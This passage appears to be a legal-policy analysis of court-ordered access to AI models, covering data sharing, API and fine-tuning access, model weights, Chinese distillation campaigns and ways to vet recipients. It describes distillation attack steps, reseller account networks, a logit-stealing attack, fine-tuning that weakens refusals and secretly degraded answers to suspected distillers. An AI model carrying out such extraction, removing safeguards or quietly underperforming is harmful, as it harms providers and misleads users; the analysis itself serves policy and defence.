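An order to share interaction data could easily give away more than its drafter intended, because the logs contain the model's replies. A rival that received ten million conversations could use the replies for distillation without paying for a single request. Developers already struggle to stop others from buying third parties' conversations, according to *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (Martindale, 2026). The drafter could instead order the provider to share only users' requests, their ratings and a short description of each failure.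 Recipients would learn less, but they would still learn what users want and where the model falls short.

Removing names would not make the requests anonymous. In 2006 AOL published the searches of about 650,000 users with numbers in place of their names, and reporters soon identified one of them from her searches. Google's court-ordered data sharing raises the same problem, and people tell chatbots far more than they type into a search box.

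Much of a developer's training data belongs to publishers, authors and other outsiders, and an order against the developer cannot give a rival a license to use their work. The most valuable part of the data is often the examples that experts wrote or graded for the developer. A well-funded rival can hire experts too, so it would struggle to show that it needs the developer's examples.

### API access, safeguards and fine-tuning

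Under an order for API access, the recipient would normally get the model with the same safeguards as other customers. It might object if the provider's own products had fewer. Suppose the provider sells a security product that looks for flaws in clients' software, and runs it on a version of its model with relaxed filters. A competing security firm buys the standard version, which refuses half the work. The firm has a valid complaint about competition, but equal treatment would mean giving it a model that helps to break into computers. An order could require the provider to publish conditions for using the relaxed version and apply them to its own product team too.

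Fine-tuning ranks higher because the customer changes the model itself. The provider decides which restrictions to lift when it relaxes filters, but neither side may know in advance what else fine-tuning will change. *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety, Even When Users Do Not Intend To!* (Qi et al., 2023) found that customers could weaken GPT-3.5 Turbo's refusals through OpenAI's own fine-tuning service, and that even harmless training examples weakened them somewhat. A provider that hosts the altered model can test it before anyone uses it and keep its filters running around it, and an order should preserve its right to do both.

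The recipient also takes a risk, because to fine-tune a rival's model it has to upload its best examples to that rival's servers. The order should therefore bar the provider from training on those examples or showing them to its product teams.

### Why the weights are the dividing line

If the recipient gets weights, the provider loses control of the model. In 2023, Meta shared the weights of its first LLaMA model with researchers whose applications it had approved. About a week later, somebody posted them on a public forum. Meta sent takedown requests, but people had already made copies. Similarly, a court could order a recipient to delete its copy, but others might already have copies. Whoever holds the weights can also remove the model's safeguards, and the provider will have no logs that might reveal it.

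Irreversibility also matters when a provider loses at trial but wins on appeal. If it was ordered to give API access, it can close the account and be roughly back where it started, but if it has handed over the model's weights, winning the appeal will not restore its position. A judge inclined to order the release of weights should at least suspend the order until the appeal is over, although by then the model may be too old to be much use to the recipient.

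Testing the model first would only partly solve the problem. People keep finding ways to make existing models more capable, with better tools and further training, so someone may discover a dangerous ability months after the model passes its tests. The provider could then add a filter to its API for every customer at once, but it would have no control over copies of the model that others hold.

A recipient may still have a fair reason to want weights. With API access, a developer that competes with the recipient can see its traffic, limit its capacity when doing so helps the developer compete, or raise the price. An order could deal with much of this by having a cloud company that already hosts the model serve the recipient, under terms that keep the recipient's requests from the developer's product teams. Windsurf already got some of its Claude capacity from such hosts. The host would need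 to screen the traffic for misuse itself, or pass the developer only what the developer needs to screen it.

The danger is smaller for an old model that open-weight models already match. But a recipient could download an open-weight model instead, so it would seldom need the order.

### What distillation takes

API access also gives away something the provider can't get back, namely the answers. A competitor that wants to train on them, usually to improve a weaker model (the student) with the help of a stronger one (the teacher), proceeds roughly as follows:

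1. It collects many tasks of the kind it wants the student to do better, such as repairing faulty code.
2. It sends them to the teacher and saves the answers, with any reasoning the teacher shows.
3. It throws out the bad answers, for instance code that does not run.
4. It trains the student on the rest. Training adjusts the student's weights so that each successive word of a saved answer becomes more probable, given the task and the words before it.
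5. It may then let the student attempt new tasks, have the teacher mark the attempts, and train the student towards answers that earn higher marks.

The student learns how the teacher behaves on those tasks and, to some extent, on similar ones. It does not acquire the teacher's weights or training data, and it may be no better than before at other tasks. If the saved answers contain hardly any refusals, the student learns to do the tasks but not when to refuse, so it may lack the teacher's safeguards.

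A student model learns more from the teacher's reasoning than from its final answers. Anthropic tested this on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software bugs to fix. A student trained on the full reasoning of Claude Opus 4.8 scored 80.4%, while one trained only on summaries of the reasoning scored 71.8%, as 许 reported in *Anthropic公布反蒸馏进展*, an article for the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn. These figures show that a provider can make distillation less effective by summarising the reasoning. Without the student's score before training, they cannot show how much distillation contributed in total.

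In 2024 an API could reveal a small part of the model. The last layer of a language model converts an internal list of numbers into a score for every word or word fragment in its vocabulary. Because the list is much shorter than the vocabulary, the scores follow a pattern that depends on that layer. Carlini and colleagues (2024), in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, used this pattern to recover the layer, up to a mathematical transformation, from two small OpenAI models for less than $20. OpenAI and Google then changed their APIs. The attack never came close to recovering a whole model and is now outdated, but an order should not require a provider to expose raw scores that it has since chosen to withhold.

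### The campaigns against American models

Companies routinely distil their own large models into cheaper ones. Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* notes that some prominent early research on reasoning built on Google's Gemini. The current dispute is about distilling a competitor's model without permission.

The most detailed public account is Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026). Anthropic accused three Chinese laboratories of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to conduct more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. It attributed over 13 million of these to MiniMax, over 3.4 million to Moonshot AI and over 150,000 to DeepSeek. All three targeted skills such as coding, reasoning and the use of software tools. DeepSeek also had Claude grade answers and write out the reasoning behind completed answers. Anthropic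 does not sell Claude in China, so the laboratories bought access through resellers that spread requests over many accounts. One reseller network ran more than 20,000 accounts at a time and mixed distillation requests with unrelated customers' traffic.

Anthropic detected MiniMax's campaign while it was still under way. When Anthropic released a new model, MiniMax redirected nearly half of its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

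In a larger case that followed, Anthropic said in a letter dated June 10 that operators affiliated with Alibaba had held more than 28.8 million exchanges with Claude through almost 25,000 accounts in just over six weeks, according to Euronext. Two other American developers reported attacks. Google described one that used 100,000 queries to Gemini, according to Lawfare, and OpenAI told a congressional committee that DeepSeek employees had found ways around its access restrictions, Just Security reported. The companies coordinate through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, according to Fudan University.

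In April the US House Foreign Affairs Committee advanced a bill that would require assessments of such attacks, publish a list of those responsible and authorise sanctions against them, according to Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence*. A day later Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, accused foreign entities, mostly in China, of distilling American models on an industrial scale, and promised to work with AI companies to identify the campaigns (PBS, 2026). But export controls did not cover unauthorised distillation in June (Osmonbekov, 2026), and by mid-October the government had not put any Chinese developer on its trade blacklist over it, according to *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026).

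Anthropic strengthened its technical defences faster. By October it had cut the data that distillers harvest by around 90 to 99%, according to early evidence in its *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026). 许 reported that it had also banned tens of thousands of accounts, some within two hours of an attack starting. API accounts created after August 31 cannot edit Claude's conversation history on its newest models, which removes one way of extracting the hidden reasoning. Accounts that keep trying to extract it face tighter limits, and since September 24 they have had to pay for requests that Anthropic's safeguards block.

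### How much distillation adds

The NSA, CISA and FBI make the strongest official claim in their September advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026). They accuse DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI of industrial-scale distillation, and call distillation the "critical core" of these companies' model development.

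A lawyer who cites the advisory will probably be asked about its dates. The agencies list American models that they say DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3. But DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, before several of those models existed, and one of them, Claude Sonnet 4.5, came out in September 2025, after the period the agencies give. The agencies may have meant later versions of R1 and V3, but that would not explain why they list Sonnet 4.5.

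Kratsios made the more modest claim that the copies did not match the full capabilities of American models but that foreign companies could sell them for less, according to the Washington Examiner's *China is conducting industrial-scale espionage to steal US AI technology* (2026). He also suggested that the copies' abilities might not last as American companies got better at detecting distillation, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026).

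SCSP, a Washington think tank, wants stronger protection for American models, but its paper *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models* is more cautious about the evidence. It describes the providers' exchange counts as unverified allegations and says that benchmarks cannot separate the effect of distillation from China's own engineering progress. Its figures support that caution. On an index combining more than 50 benchmarks, the gap between the best American and Chinese models shrank from about 26 points in September 2023 to about 3 in January 2025, before most of the reported campaigns, and had widened to about 9 by November 2025.

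The effects of making distillation harder may provide better evidence. Z.AI missed its November date for GLM-5.5, partly because safeguards against distillation had become more effective, according to an unnamed source in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). If the source is right, Z.AI was relying on distillation for its flagship. But the same week, it released GLM-5.4, built on an existing model, and said a new design let it match the performance of models about three or four times its size.

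On this evidence, distillation saves developers time and money in building particular skills, especially coding, but nobody has shown that it accounts for most of what Chinese models can do. A recipient that already has a strong model, as SpaceX does with Grok, probably has less to learn from a competitor than the Chinese laboratories had. It would gain most where the provider leads, which is also where the provider has most to lose.

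### What a campaign costs

The price of API access does little to deter distillation. Anthropic counted exchanges and gave no number of tokens (the word fragments by which developers bill), so assume 2,000 tokens of output for each. At $15 per million tokens, which Anthropic charged for its mid-range Sonnet models in 2025, the February campaigns would have cost:

16 million exchanges × 2,000 tokens = 32 billion tokens

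32,000 million tokens × $15 per million = $480,000

At $25 per million tokens, the price of Claude Opus 4.6 when Anthropic published its account, the total is $800,000. Prices change with each model, so a court should use the price of the model in dispute. Every extra dollar per million tokens adds $32,000 to the total.

The calculation leaves out prompt tokens. These cost less than answer tokens but can far outnumber them in coding work, where the model rereads long files. On the other hand, the NSA, CISA and the FBI found that the companies saved money by buying premium subscriptions in bulk and sharing them among developers. The total volume has probably grown since February, because Anthropic has turned away trillions of tokens of paid traffic from distillers, according to 许.

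DeepSeek put the cost of training V3 at about $5.6 million, so $480,000 would be less than a tenth of that. The three agencies call DeepSeek's figure misleading because it omits the true cost of the distilled data. DeepSeek said the figure covered only the final training run, not earlier research and experiments. On the assumptions above, the 150,000 exchanges that Anthropic attributed to DeepSeek would have cost only $4,500. The agencies' objection therefore makes sense only if DeepSeek took far more data from other models, or if "true cost" means what DeepSeek would have spent to produce such data itself.

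Ramzanali and Wheeler estimate that a model can cost hundreds of millions of dollars to build, and $480,000 is well under 1% of that. The student's developer still needs a capable model to start from and the processors to train it, so $480,000 alone does not buy a finished competitor. But the bill would be minor for a rival already spending hundreds of millions, and a regulated price based on the cost of answering requests would reduce it further.

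### Which restraints an order can preserve

Terms of use, account bans and rate limits are now the main restraints on distillation, and a duty to serve direct rivals weakens all three. The Chinese laboratories needed thousands of false accounts because Anthropic would not knowingly sell to them, whereas a recipient with a court order needs only one account, in its own name. NSA, CISA and FBI advise developers to watch for new accounts that immediately use their maximum allowance and for traffic on the scale of a large company. A popular code editor with such an order would show both signs from the first day, and so would look suspicious.

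A named domestic rival is in one respect easier to restrain than an anonymous foreign one, because it has assets within the court's reach and can be fined or made to delete a model. The Federal Trade Commission has obtained such deletions, for example in its 2021 settlement with the photo app Everalbum over facial recognition. Deletion comes too late if the recipient has already published the weights, so the access order should let the provider seek an injunction before a suspect model is released.

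The order can preserve a ban on distillation, but not a blanket ban on using the service to compete, because the recipient is by definition a competitor. A workable clause would be: "The recipient may use outputs to serve its customers. It may not use them, or let anyone else use them, to train another model, to grade its answers or to select its training data." In the Cursor hypothetical, this clause would let Cursor show OpenAI's answers to programmers but stop it from passing them to the team that trains Grok or selling its conversation logs to anyone else. An independent auditor would need access to Grok's training records to check compliance.

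The drafter also has to decide whether the recipient's engineers may use the model to write ordinary software, including software for AI research. According to NSA, CISA and FBI, MiniMax used Claude Code for internal programming as well as distilling Claude. A clause that prohibits only training on the model's outputs would still allow engineers to write software with the model.

The provider should keep the right to suspend an account without getting permission first. MiniMax switched to a new model within a day, so a provider that had to wait a week for a hearing would lose most of the benefit of suspension. But permanent termination ends the access that the court ordered, so the provider should have to prove the breach first.

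The provider can keep rate limits if it sets them by the same formula for all comparable customers, but they will catch few campaigns like MiniMax's. A code editor with many users could quickly generate 13 million legitimate exchanges about coding, the field MiniMax targeted. Tens of thousands of variations on the same narrow prompts, sent across coordinated accounts, revealed the campaigns. To find that pattern in a recipient's traffic, the provider needs a stable code for each end user. The order should require the recipient to supply this code without the user's name.

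Providers can also keep automated blocking. 许 reported that Anthropic puts the rate at which its classifiers wrongly block requests below 0.1%. That could still mean up to 13,000 errors in 13 million requests. A recipient should be able to compare its rate with similar customers' rates, because a much higher one would suggest either distillation or discrimination.

If an equal-treatment rule counts the developer's own products as customers, as Ramzanali and Rajan propose, and those products can read the model's full reasoning, a rival could demand to read it too. Given the gap between 80.4% and 71.8% in Anthropic's test, this would give the rival some of the developer's most useful training material. The order should therefore exempt reasoning that the provider withholds from all outside customers. The limits on editing conversation history are harder to judge, because they block one method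 of extraction but may also hamper a code editor that lets programmers switch between developers' models mid-task. The provider should have to offer such an editor a workable alternative.

Secret countermeasures are the hardest to reconcile with compelled access. The three agencies recommend subtly altering the answers given to suspected distillers to make the data less valuable. In June 2026 Anthropic announced similar safeguards against people who use Fable 5 to develop competing models. According to a passage quoted by Willison (2026), the safeguards would make the model less effective without telling the user, and Anthropic estimated that they would affect about 0.03% of traffic. If a provider used such measures against a recipient, they would look exactly like foreclosure, because a rival would be getting a worse product and could not find out why. The order could allow them only if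 the provider reports each use, with its evidence, to an independent monitor at the time. The monitor could then keep the measure secret from the recipient for a short period, and end the measure if the evidence is weak.

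## Deciding which rivals qualify

Someone has to check the firms that ask for access, and the provider is a poor choice because it competes with them. In banking, a public regulator checks them. In the American case against Google over search, the government plaintiffs do, with advice from a technical committee. Anthropic itself picked the users of its Claude Mythos model when it decided in April 2026 not to sell the model openly, for fear that hackers would misuse it.

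### Licences in banking

PSD2 sets different entry tests for account-information firms, such as budgeting apps, and payment-initiation firms, which make payments from a customer's account.

An account-information firm only has to register with its national regulator. It submits a business plan with a three-year budget, describes its internal controls, and explains how it would handle security incidents, protect payment data and keep running after a failure. Its directors must show they are of good repute, and it needs liability insurance or a comparable guarantee. A payment-initiation firm needs a full licence, so it must also have at least €50,000 in capital and name every shareholder who owns 10% or more. The regulator has three months to decide on a complete application, and its approval is valid throughout the EU. The UK's Financial Conduct Authority applies similar rules.

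PSD2 does not require account-information firms to name their large shareholders. That may be tolerable for a budgeting app, which can access only the records of customers who consent. But OpenAI dropped Cursor because of who had bought it, so an order compelling access to AI models would have to cover ownership.

A bank in the EU recognises an approved firm in four steps:

1. The regulator enters the firm in a public national register, which feeds a central register at the European Banking Authority.
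2. The firm buys a digital certificate from an approved issuer. The certificate states its authorisation number, its regulator and the services it may provide.
3. The firm presents the certificate whenever it connects to the bank.
4. The bank's computers check that an approved issuer signed the certificate, that it is still valid, and that it covers the service requested.

The bank never assesses the firm's merits, so it cannot use vetting to delay a competitor. But a certificate can remain valid after a regulator withdraws the firm's licence, and until someone revokes it, a bank that checks only certificates will keep admitting the firm. Certificates can also lose recognition for political reasons. British firms could no longer use their EU certificates once the Brexit transition ended, and the UK had to accept a different kind.

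Australia's Consumer Data Right, which lets people send their bank and energy data to firms of their choice, sets different entry requirements for different levels of access. For unrestricted accreditation, a firm must satisfy the competition regulator that it is fit and proper and supply an independent report on its security. A firm with sponsored accreditation assesses its own security, but can collect data only through a sponsor that has unrestricted accreditation. A firm without accreditation can take part as the representative of an accredited company, which is responsible for its conduct.

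The lower tiers save small firms the cost of an independent security report, but these firms handle data that is just as sensitive. The tiers work only if the sponsor supervises the firm properly, and a sponsor that competes with the firm has a reason to overcharge or obstruct it. An AI regime that copied this system would need sponsors that do not sell a competing product.

### The Google search judgment

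A federal court found in August 2024 that Google had illegally maintained monopolies in search and search advertising. Judge Amit Mehta chose the remedies in September 2025 and ordered them that December in the US District Court for the District of Columbia's *Final Judgment* (2025). The judgment lasts six years and requires Google to share two sets of data with "Qualified Competitors" at marginal cost.

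The first set, from Google's index of the web, lists the pages and their duplicates, when Google first saw and last visited each one, a spam score, and the type of device the page suits. The second records how American users behave when they search. It covers the data behind GLUE, a Google model that draws on what people do with search results, and RankEmbed, another Google model that helps match queries with pages. Google must release the user data at least twice, after the plaintiffs have settled the privacy safeguards.

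The court refused to make Google sell its Chrome browser or, if other remedies failed, its Android operating system, as the Congressional Research Service's *Federal Court Endorses Behavioral Remedies, Rejects Structural Relief* (2025) explains. It also refused to order Google to share advertising data, because the plaintiffs had not shown how this would increase competition. The ruling is the nearest American precedent for opening a technology company's data. Its most important limit for an AI case is that the clause on user data does not require Google to disclose algorithms, ranking signals or "post-trained LLMs", meaning finished large language models.

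#### Who counts as a qualified competitor

The judgment first defines a competitor as any company that provides, or might start to provide, a general search engine, search text ads or a generative AI product in the United States. An AI product counts only if one of its main functions is answering questions on a wide variety of topics. ChatGPT counts, but Cursor probably does not, because it is mainly a tool for writing code.

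To qualify, a competitor must also:

- meet data-security standards that the technical committee recommends and the plaintiffs approve;
- agree to regular security and privacy audits by the committee;
- show that it plans to invest and compete in or with the search or search-ad markets;
- pose no risk to the national security of the United States.

The judgment does not define such a risk. The plaintiffs decide whether an applicant qualifies, in consultation with the committee, so in practice the Justice Department will probably decide. Google had wanted the court to do so.

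Certification lasts a year. According to the same court's *Memorandum Opinion* (2025), Google wanted annual renewal because a company might qualify, collect the data and then abandon its plans to compete. The plaintiffs called renewal red tape and preferred to audit companies that aroused suspicion. Mehta sided with Google because the damage may be done before anyone has a reason to start an audit. He expected established companies such as Microsoft, DuckDuckGo and OpenAI to renew without trouble. His objection to audits applies even more strongly to model weights.

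#### What a qualified competitor may do

A qualified competitor may use the shared data only to serve users through a search engine, search ads or an AI product. It may not sell or share the data unless the committee or the court agrees. The plaintiffs feared that the limit on use would stop rivals from improving their systems, but Mehta read it to allow improvements to algorithms and products.

Google must also supply search results through an API for up to five years. In the first year a competitor may use these for at most 40% of its American queries, and the limit then falls, so that the competitor has to build its own search engine. The District Court was stricter about AI here, and agreed with Google that competitors should not train language models on the results. It intended competitors to rely on the results only temporarily, while using the shared data to improve their own search.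 This supports a ban on distillation in an AI order, since model answers supplied through an API are closer to search results than to the shared data.

The API terms also let Google act against breaches. If it believes in good faith that a competitor has broken its agreement on search results, it may use its contractual rights at once, as long as it tells the committee at the same time. For search ads, it must give notice first, and it has to wait at least two weeks if the plaintiffs then go to court. An AI order should follow the terms for search results because distillers work quickly.

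Google has to answer queries from a competitor's human users, but not "synthetic queries", which are generated by machines. An AI order should not copy this restriction, because a coding agent may send a model dozens of requests after a programmer types a single sentence. Access should depend on whether a request serves a real customer's task, even if a machine generated it.

#### The committee and the applicants' secrets

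The technical committee has five members with expertise in fields such as software, AI, economics and data security. Google, the Justice Department and the states led by Colorado each choose one member, and those three choose the other two. Google pays for the committee, which may inspect Google's source code. By February 2026 the two sides were arguing about the members' workload and pay, according to PYMNTS. The plaintiffs wanted full-time members on salaries like those of senior Silicon Valley executives.

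Committee members may not work for Google or a competitor for a year after they leave. The US Department of Justice and Google's *Joint Status Report* (2026) proposes a list of competitors to make that rule clearer, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta, SpaceXAI and the Chinese company DeepSeek. The list restricts where committee members can work next, but does not entitle the companies on it to any data. DeepSeek would still have to meet the national-security condition to receive data.

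To qualify, applicants must describe how they intend to compete with Google, and a DuckDuckGo executive warned that Google would be able to read these plans, according to Courthouse News Service's *DOJ takes aim at Google's access to rival data*. The Colorado group wanted to hide the plans even from Google's outside lawyers unless the judge ordered disclosure. Mehta chose a middle course in the US District Court for the District of Columbia's *Order* (2026) of May 29. Google may see information behind a recommendation to certify a company only if it believes in good faith that it needs the information to decide whether to object, and it can bring any dispute to him.

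For AI, a drafter could split the application into two parts. The provider would see the part on ownership and security, since it may know of a breach that the applicant left out. Only the monitor would see the business plan.

#### The appeal

Google appealed in January 2026 and asked the court to suspend parts of the judgment. Mehta refused in May because the sharing with competitors was still months away, according to MLex's *Google denied move to stay judgment in US DOJ search monopoly suit* (2026). The Justice Department must give 45 days' notice before any competitor gets access, so that Google can ask again for a suspension. The enforcers have also appealed to overturn the decision that lets Google keep sharing advertising revenue with Apple and others, as MediaPost's *Google Search Remedies Too Weak, Feds Tell Appeals Court* (2026) reported. Both sides asked for a hearing as early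 as December 9, according to Law360's *DOJ, Google Want DC Circ. 'Priority' For Search Appeal*.

In October, 13 months after the remedies opinion, Google was still telling the trial court that the enforcers' proposals went beyond the opinion. Such a delay would be too long for a frontier model, so a court using this procedure for AI would need the security standards and assessors in place before ordering access.

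### The European duty to share search data

Article 6(11) of the EU's Digital Markets Act gives search engine providers a similar right. Google must give any provider of an online search engine access to data on rankings, queries, clicks and views on fair, reasonable and non-discriminatory terms, after anonymising any personal data. The article does not require the recipient to pass a security audit, present an investment plan or address national security concerns.

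The EU thus relies on making the data safe, while the American judgment also requires checks on who receives it. To comply with the EU rules, Google released only queries that at least 30 signed-in users had entered over 13 months. DuckDuckGo complained that this left out about 99% of queries, including the rare ones that a small search engine can learn most from. The American court also required privacy techniques, including a minimum number of users per entry, according to the National Taxpayers Union's *Google Antitrust Ruling*. But where recipients have agreed to audits and limits on use, a regulator can reasonably accept a lower minimum, which makes the data more useful.

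In January 2026 the European Commission opened proceedings to specify what Google must do under Article 6(11). The questions included how to anonymise the data and whether AI chatbot providers are eligible for it. The Act gives the Commission six months to finish, so anyone relying on the article should start from the resulting decision rather than Google's original programme.

The European approach doesn't carry over to model weights, because no equivalent of anonymisation lets anyone be sure that a dangerous ability has been removed from a model. Nearly all the protection for weights therefore has to come from choosing who receives them.

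### Anthropic's choice of partners

Anthropic announced Project Glasswing on April 7, 2026. The project gave selected organisations, including Amazon, Apple, Microsoft and Cisco, access to its Mythos model to look for flaws in their own products, according to Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Limits Mythos Model Release in Bid to Stave Off Hacks* (2026). Mythos had found thousands of security flaws in a single day, some of them in every major operating system and web browser. Members could use the model only to find and fix security flaws. The project began with about 50 organisations and grew to about 200.

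The security case for this is strong. A flaw in a popular browser endangers all its users until the maker fixes it, so the makers of widely used software should have the model before criminals do. Each extra member also adds employees who might leak access. Anthropic could choose its partners in weeks, whereas certification under the Google judgment has taken more than a year to set up.

The treatment of Europe shows the drawbacks. By mid-May, the European Commission had sought access to Mythos for weeks and held four or five meetings with Anthropic, according to *Anthropic shuts the EU out of its most advanced cyber AI model* (Schaefer, 2026). Large American banks already had the model, while European banks did not. OpenAI was offering the EU its own cybersecurity model. Harry Law, a Cambridge researcher quoted by Schaefer, suggested that Anthropic wanted the best outside testers with the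 least risk of leaks and bureaucracy. Unlike the EU's AI Office, the UK's AI Security Institute had a record as a tester. The White House also opposed wider access, so the choice was not entirely Anthropic's.

Anthropic had decided by June 1 to give the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, access to Mythos, according to Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic to Give Mythos to First EU Body Ahead of Wider Release* (2026). Euronews' *The EU got access to Anthropic's most powerful model, three months later* (2026) reported that the Commission did not confirm ENISA's access to the newer Mythos 5 until September 10, three months after selected partners got it. The American export directive of June may explain part of the delay. ENISA is a public agency with no competitors, and the Commission can negotiate for it. A small security company in the same position would have had much less chance of changing Anthropic's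 mind.

#### Whether the selection was lawful

Madhavi Singh, writing for the competition policy site ProMarket, argues that Glasswing may break section 1 of the Sherman Act, which prohibits agreements that restrain trade. Singh's first concern is that the members, many of them competitors, exchange technical information and best practices in private. The second is that the project could amount to a concerted refusal to deal, in which companies jointly shut out others. Google could use Mythos to secure its browser while makers of competing browsers could not, and CrowdStrike was a member while smaller security companies were not. Singh adds that outsiders do not know how Anthropic decided what counts as critical infrastructure, and that AI companies have exaggerated dangers before. In 2019 OpenAI held back GPT-2 as too dangerous, but the large-scale harm it feared did not occur after the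 model was released.

The information exchange is a more serious problem than the alleged joint refusal. A joint refusal claim needs proof that the members agreed to keep others out, and Singh offers none. If Anthropic alone chose the members, the lenient American rules on a single company's refusal apply. Evidence that Google or CrowdStrike had a say in admissions would change that, but even then a court would not automatically condemn the project. In *Northwest Wholesale Stationers* (1985), the Supreme Court reserved automatic condemnation mainly for groups that have market power or control something competitors need. But members with sole access to Mythos might well be such a group.

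The comparison with GPT-2 is weak because Mythos had already found real flaws in software that billions of people use. But the comparison does show why someone other than the developer should test claims that a model is dangerous.

Singh proposes that such projects ask the Justice Department for a business review letter, in which the department says whether it intends to challenge a plan. The department could examine the security reasons, the limits on what members share and how long the exclusivity lasts. It issued such letters quickly for medical suppliers during the Covid-19 pandemic. A letter would not prevent a later lawsuit, but it would make one less likely.

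Published criteria would help more, because an excluded company could check whether it met them. For a model that finds software flaws, the main criterion could be how many people or essential services depend on the applicant's code. That would still favour Google and Microsoft, but it would also admit two volunteers who maintain free software that half the world's servers run on, and exclude a large company whose software few people use.

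### A test for AI recipients

An order could combine the best parts of these systems in five conditions:

1. The applicant names everyone who owns 10% or more of it, can appoint its directors or can direct how it uses the asset. It reports any change before it takes effect.
2. It protects the asset to a stated security level, and an independent assessor confirms this.
3. It uses the asset only for the products named in its application.
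4. It passes the asset to nobody else without the monitor's permission.
5. It accepts audits and renews its certification every year.

The 10% threshold comes from payment licences, but AI needs the broader wording too, because an investor with 5% of the shares may have a contract that gives it the company's technology. The duty to report changes matters because ownership can change between annual renewals. OpenAI was about to buy Windsurf in May 2025, but Cognition owned it by July. Ownership by a competitor should lead to closer checks on how the applicant uses the asset, not to disqualification.

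The test omits the Google judgment's requirement that companies have a plan to compete. The court wanted to restore competition in search, so it needed companies that would build search engines. A company like Cursor needs a model for a product it already sells, and should not have to promise to train its own.

When a rival wants to use a model that anyone can buy through an API, the provider should apply only the checks it applies to other customers. Stricter checks would be discriminatory, except for the limits on distillation that are needed when the customer is a direct competitor. The full test applies to requests for user data, for models with restricted release and, if a court ever orders access to them, for weights.

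#### How secure the recipient must be

*Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), by the American research institute RAND, sets out the best-known scale for protecting weights, with five security levels defined by the attackers they should stop.

| Level | Attackers it should stop | Rough scale of the attack |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs | One person, several days, up to $1,000 |
| 2 | Professional hackers looking for easy targets | One person, several weeks, up to $10,000 |
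| 3 | Criminal gangs and insiders | Ten experts, several months, up to $1 million |
| 4 | Leading state hacking agencies in their ordinary operations | 100 people, a year, up to $10 million |
| 5 | The most capable states in their top-priority operations | 1,000 people, several years, up to $1 billion |

RAND recommends specific measures for each level, such as keeping weights in fewer places and limiting how fast anyone can copy them out. It expected level 5 to take years and probably require help from national security agencies. RAND does not certify companies, so an order that required level 3 would have to appoint an assessor.

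A recipient of weights should meet at least the provider's own level, since a thief will choose whichever holder is easier to rob. Even equal security does not keep the risk equal. Suppose that each holder has a 2% chance of losing the weights in a given year, independently of the others. The chance that at least one of five holders loses them is:

1 − 0.98⁵ ≈ 9.6%

The 2% is an assumption, but the risk grows with each new recipient whatever the figure. A court should therefore cap the number of rivals that receive model weights, even if more qualify.

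RAND's levels fit API access less well, because the recipient holds only keys, which a thief can use until someone notices the theft. For a restricted model, the order should require the recipient to keep keys off ordinary office systems, replace them often and report any loss within hours.

### Three applicants

#### A well-funded rival laboratory

An American laboratory that trains its own frontier models would easily meet the conditions on identity and security, because it already protects its own model weights. The condition on permitted use is harder to meet, because the laboratory has the staff and processors to distil the provider's model, and its product and research teams may share an office. It should qualify for API access only if it keeps the two teams apart, with separate accounts for the product team, and lets an auditor inspect its training records.

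The laboratory would have a weak claim to weights. It can build a model itself, so it would struggle to prove need, and it would learn the most from reverse-engineering the provider's model. If it wants access only until its next model is ready, the court could borrow the declining cap from the Google judgment, perhaps letting the laboratory send the provider 40% of its requests in the first six months and none after 18 months.

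#### A ten-person start-up

The start-up is easier to trust with a competitor's model because it has little ability to train its own. But with one part-time engineer handling security, it might reach RAND's security level 2 at best, so it should not receive weights. For an ordinary commercial model, it needs only to pass the provider's usual account checks.

If the start-up wants a restricted model, perhaps to check hospital software for flaws, the order could follow the Australian approach and let a cloud company that meets the full test sponsor it. The cloud company would hold the keys, screen the requests and answer to the monitor. The start-up would work inside the cloud company's system and never connect to the model directly. It would pay the cloud company a fee, which the order should limit. Without a sponsor, the cost of an independent security assessment could exclude most small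 applicants, leaving only large companies to benefit from the order.

#### A foreign-owned firm

Nationality alone is a poor test of whether a company can safely be given access. A Dutch-owned company with its staff and servers in Ohio may be safer than an American one that sends its data to contractors in a dozen countries. The monitor needs to know who can give the company orders, who can access the asset and from where, and whether a foreign government could force any of them to hand the asset over.

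If the answers raise no concern, the company should get ordinary API access on the same terms as everyone else. For a restricted model or for weights, the government should decide whether the company is a security risk, because the provider has a commercial reason to find that it is. The order should set a deadline for this decision, say 30 days. The Google judgment doesn't set one, and an indefinite delay has the same effect on a company as a refusal.

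A company that fails because of its parent might still qualify if the parent is kept away from the model. Some foreign-owned American defence contractors work under proxy agreements, which put government-approved US citizens in charge of the subsidiary and keep the parent out of classified work. A foreign-owned AI company could accept similar terms and hold the model in a subsidiary that its parent cannot access. This would not be enough if the parent answers to a government that the United States regards as hostile, because an employee under pressure at home might copy the model. DeepSeek would almost certainly fail for that reason, although it counts as a competitor in the Google case.

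## Securing the connection: lessons from open banking

A recipient that passes every check still needs a safe connection to the provider. Open banking is a useful example because its regulators had to replace an unsafe method that many people already used.

### Logging in as the customer

Before banks had to offer APIs, budgeting apps usually asked customers for their online banking passwords. The app logged in to the bank's website as the customer and copied the balances and transactions, a method called screen scraping. Some payment firms, such as Germany's Sofort, also used customers' logins to make transfers.

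A password let the app do far more than it needed to. To add up somebody's spending on food, an app only has to read one account. With the password it could also read their savings and mortgage, and at some banks change their address or send money. The password didn't expire, so a customer who stopped trusting one app had to change the password, which cut off every other app as well. A company that stored a million passwords was also an attractive target for hackers.

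Screen scraping also left no clear record of who had logged in. The bank's log showed every login with the customer's password as the customer's own, so if money disappeared, the bank could not easily tell whether the customer, the app or a thief had sent it.

The method's one advantage for rivals was that it worked without the bank's help. A bank that has to build an API for its competitors may build a bad one. The EU's detailed security rules under PSD2, which applied from September 2019, therefore let third parties go back to the customer login page when a bank's API failed, as long as they identified themselves. The rules presumed a failure if five requests in a row each went unanswered for 30 seconds. Regulators could exempt a bank from allowing this if its API worked well.

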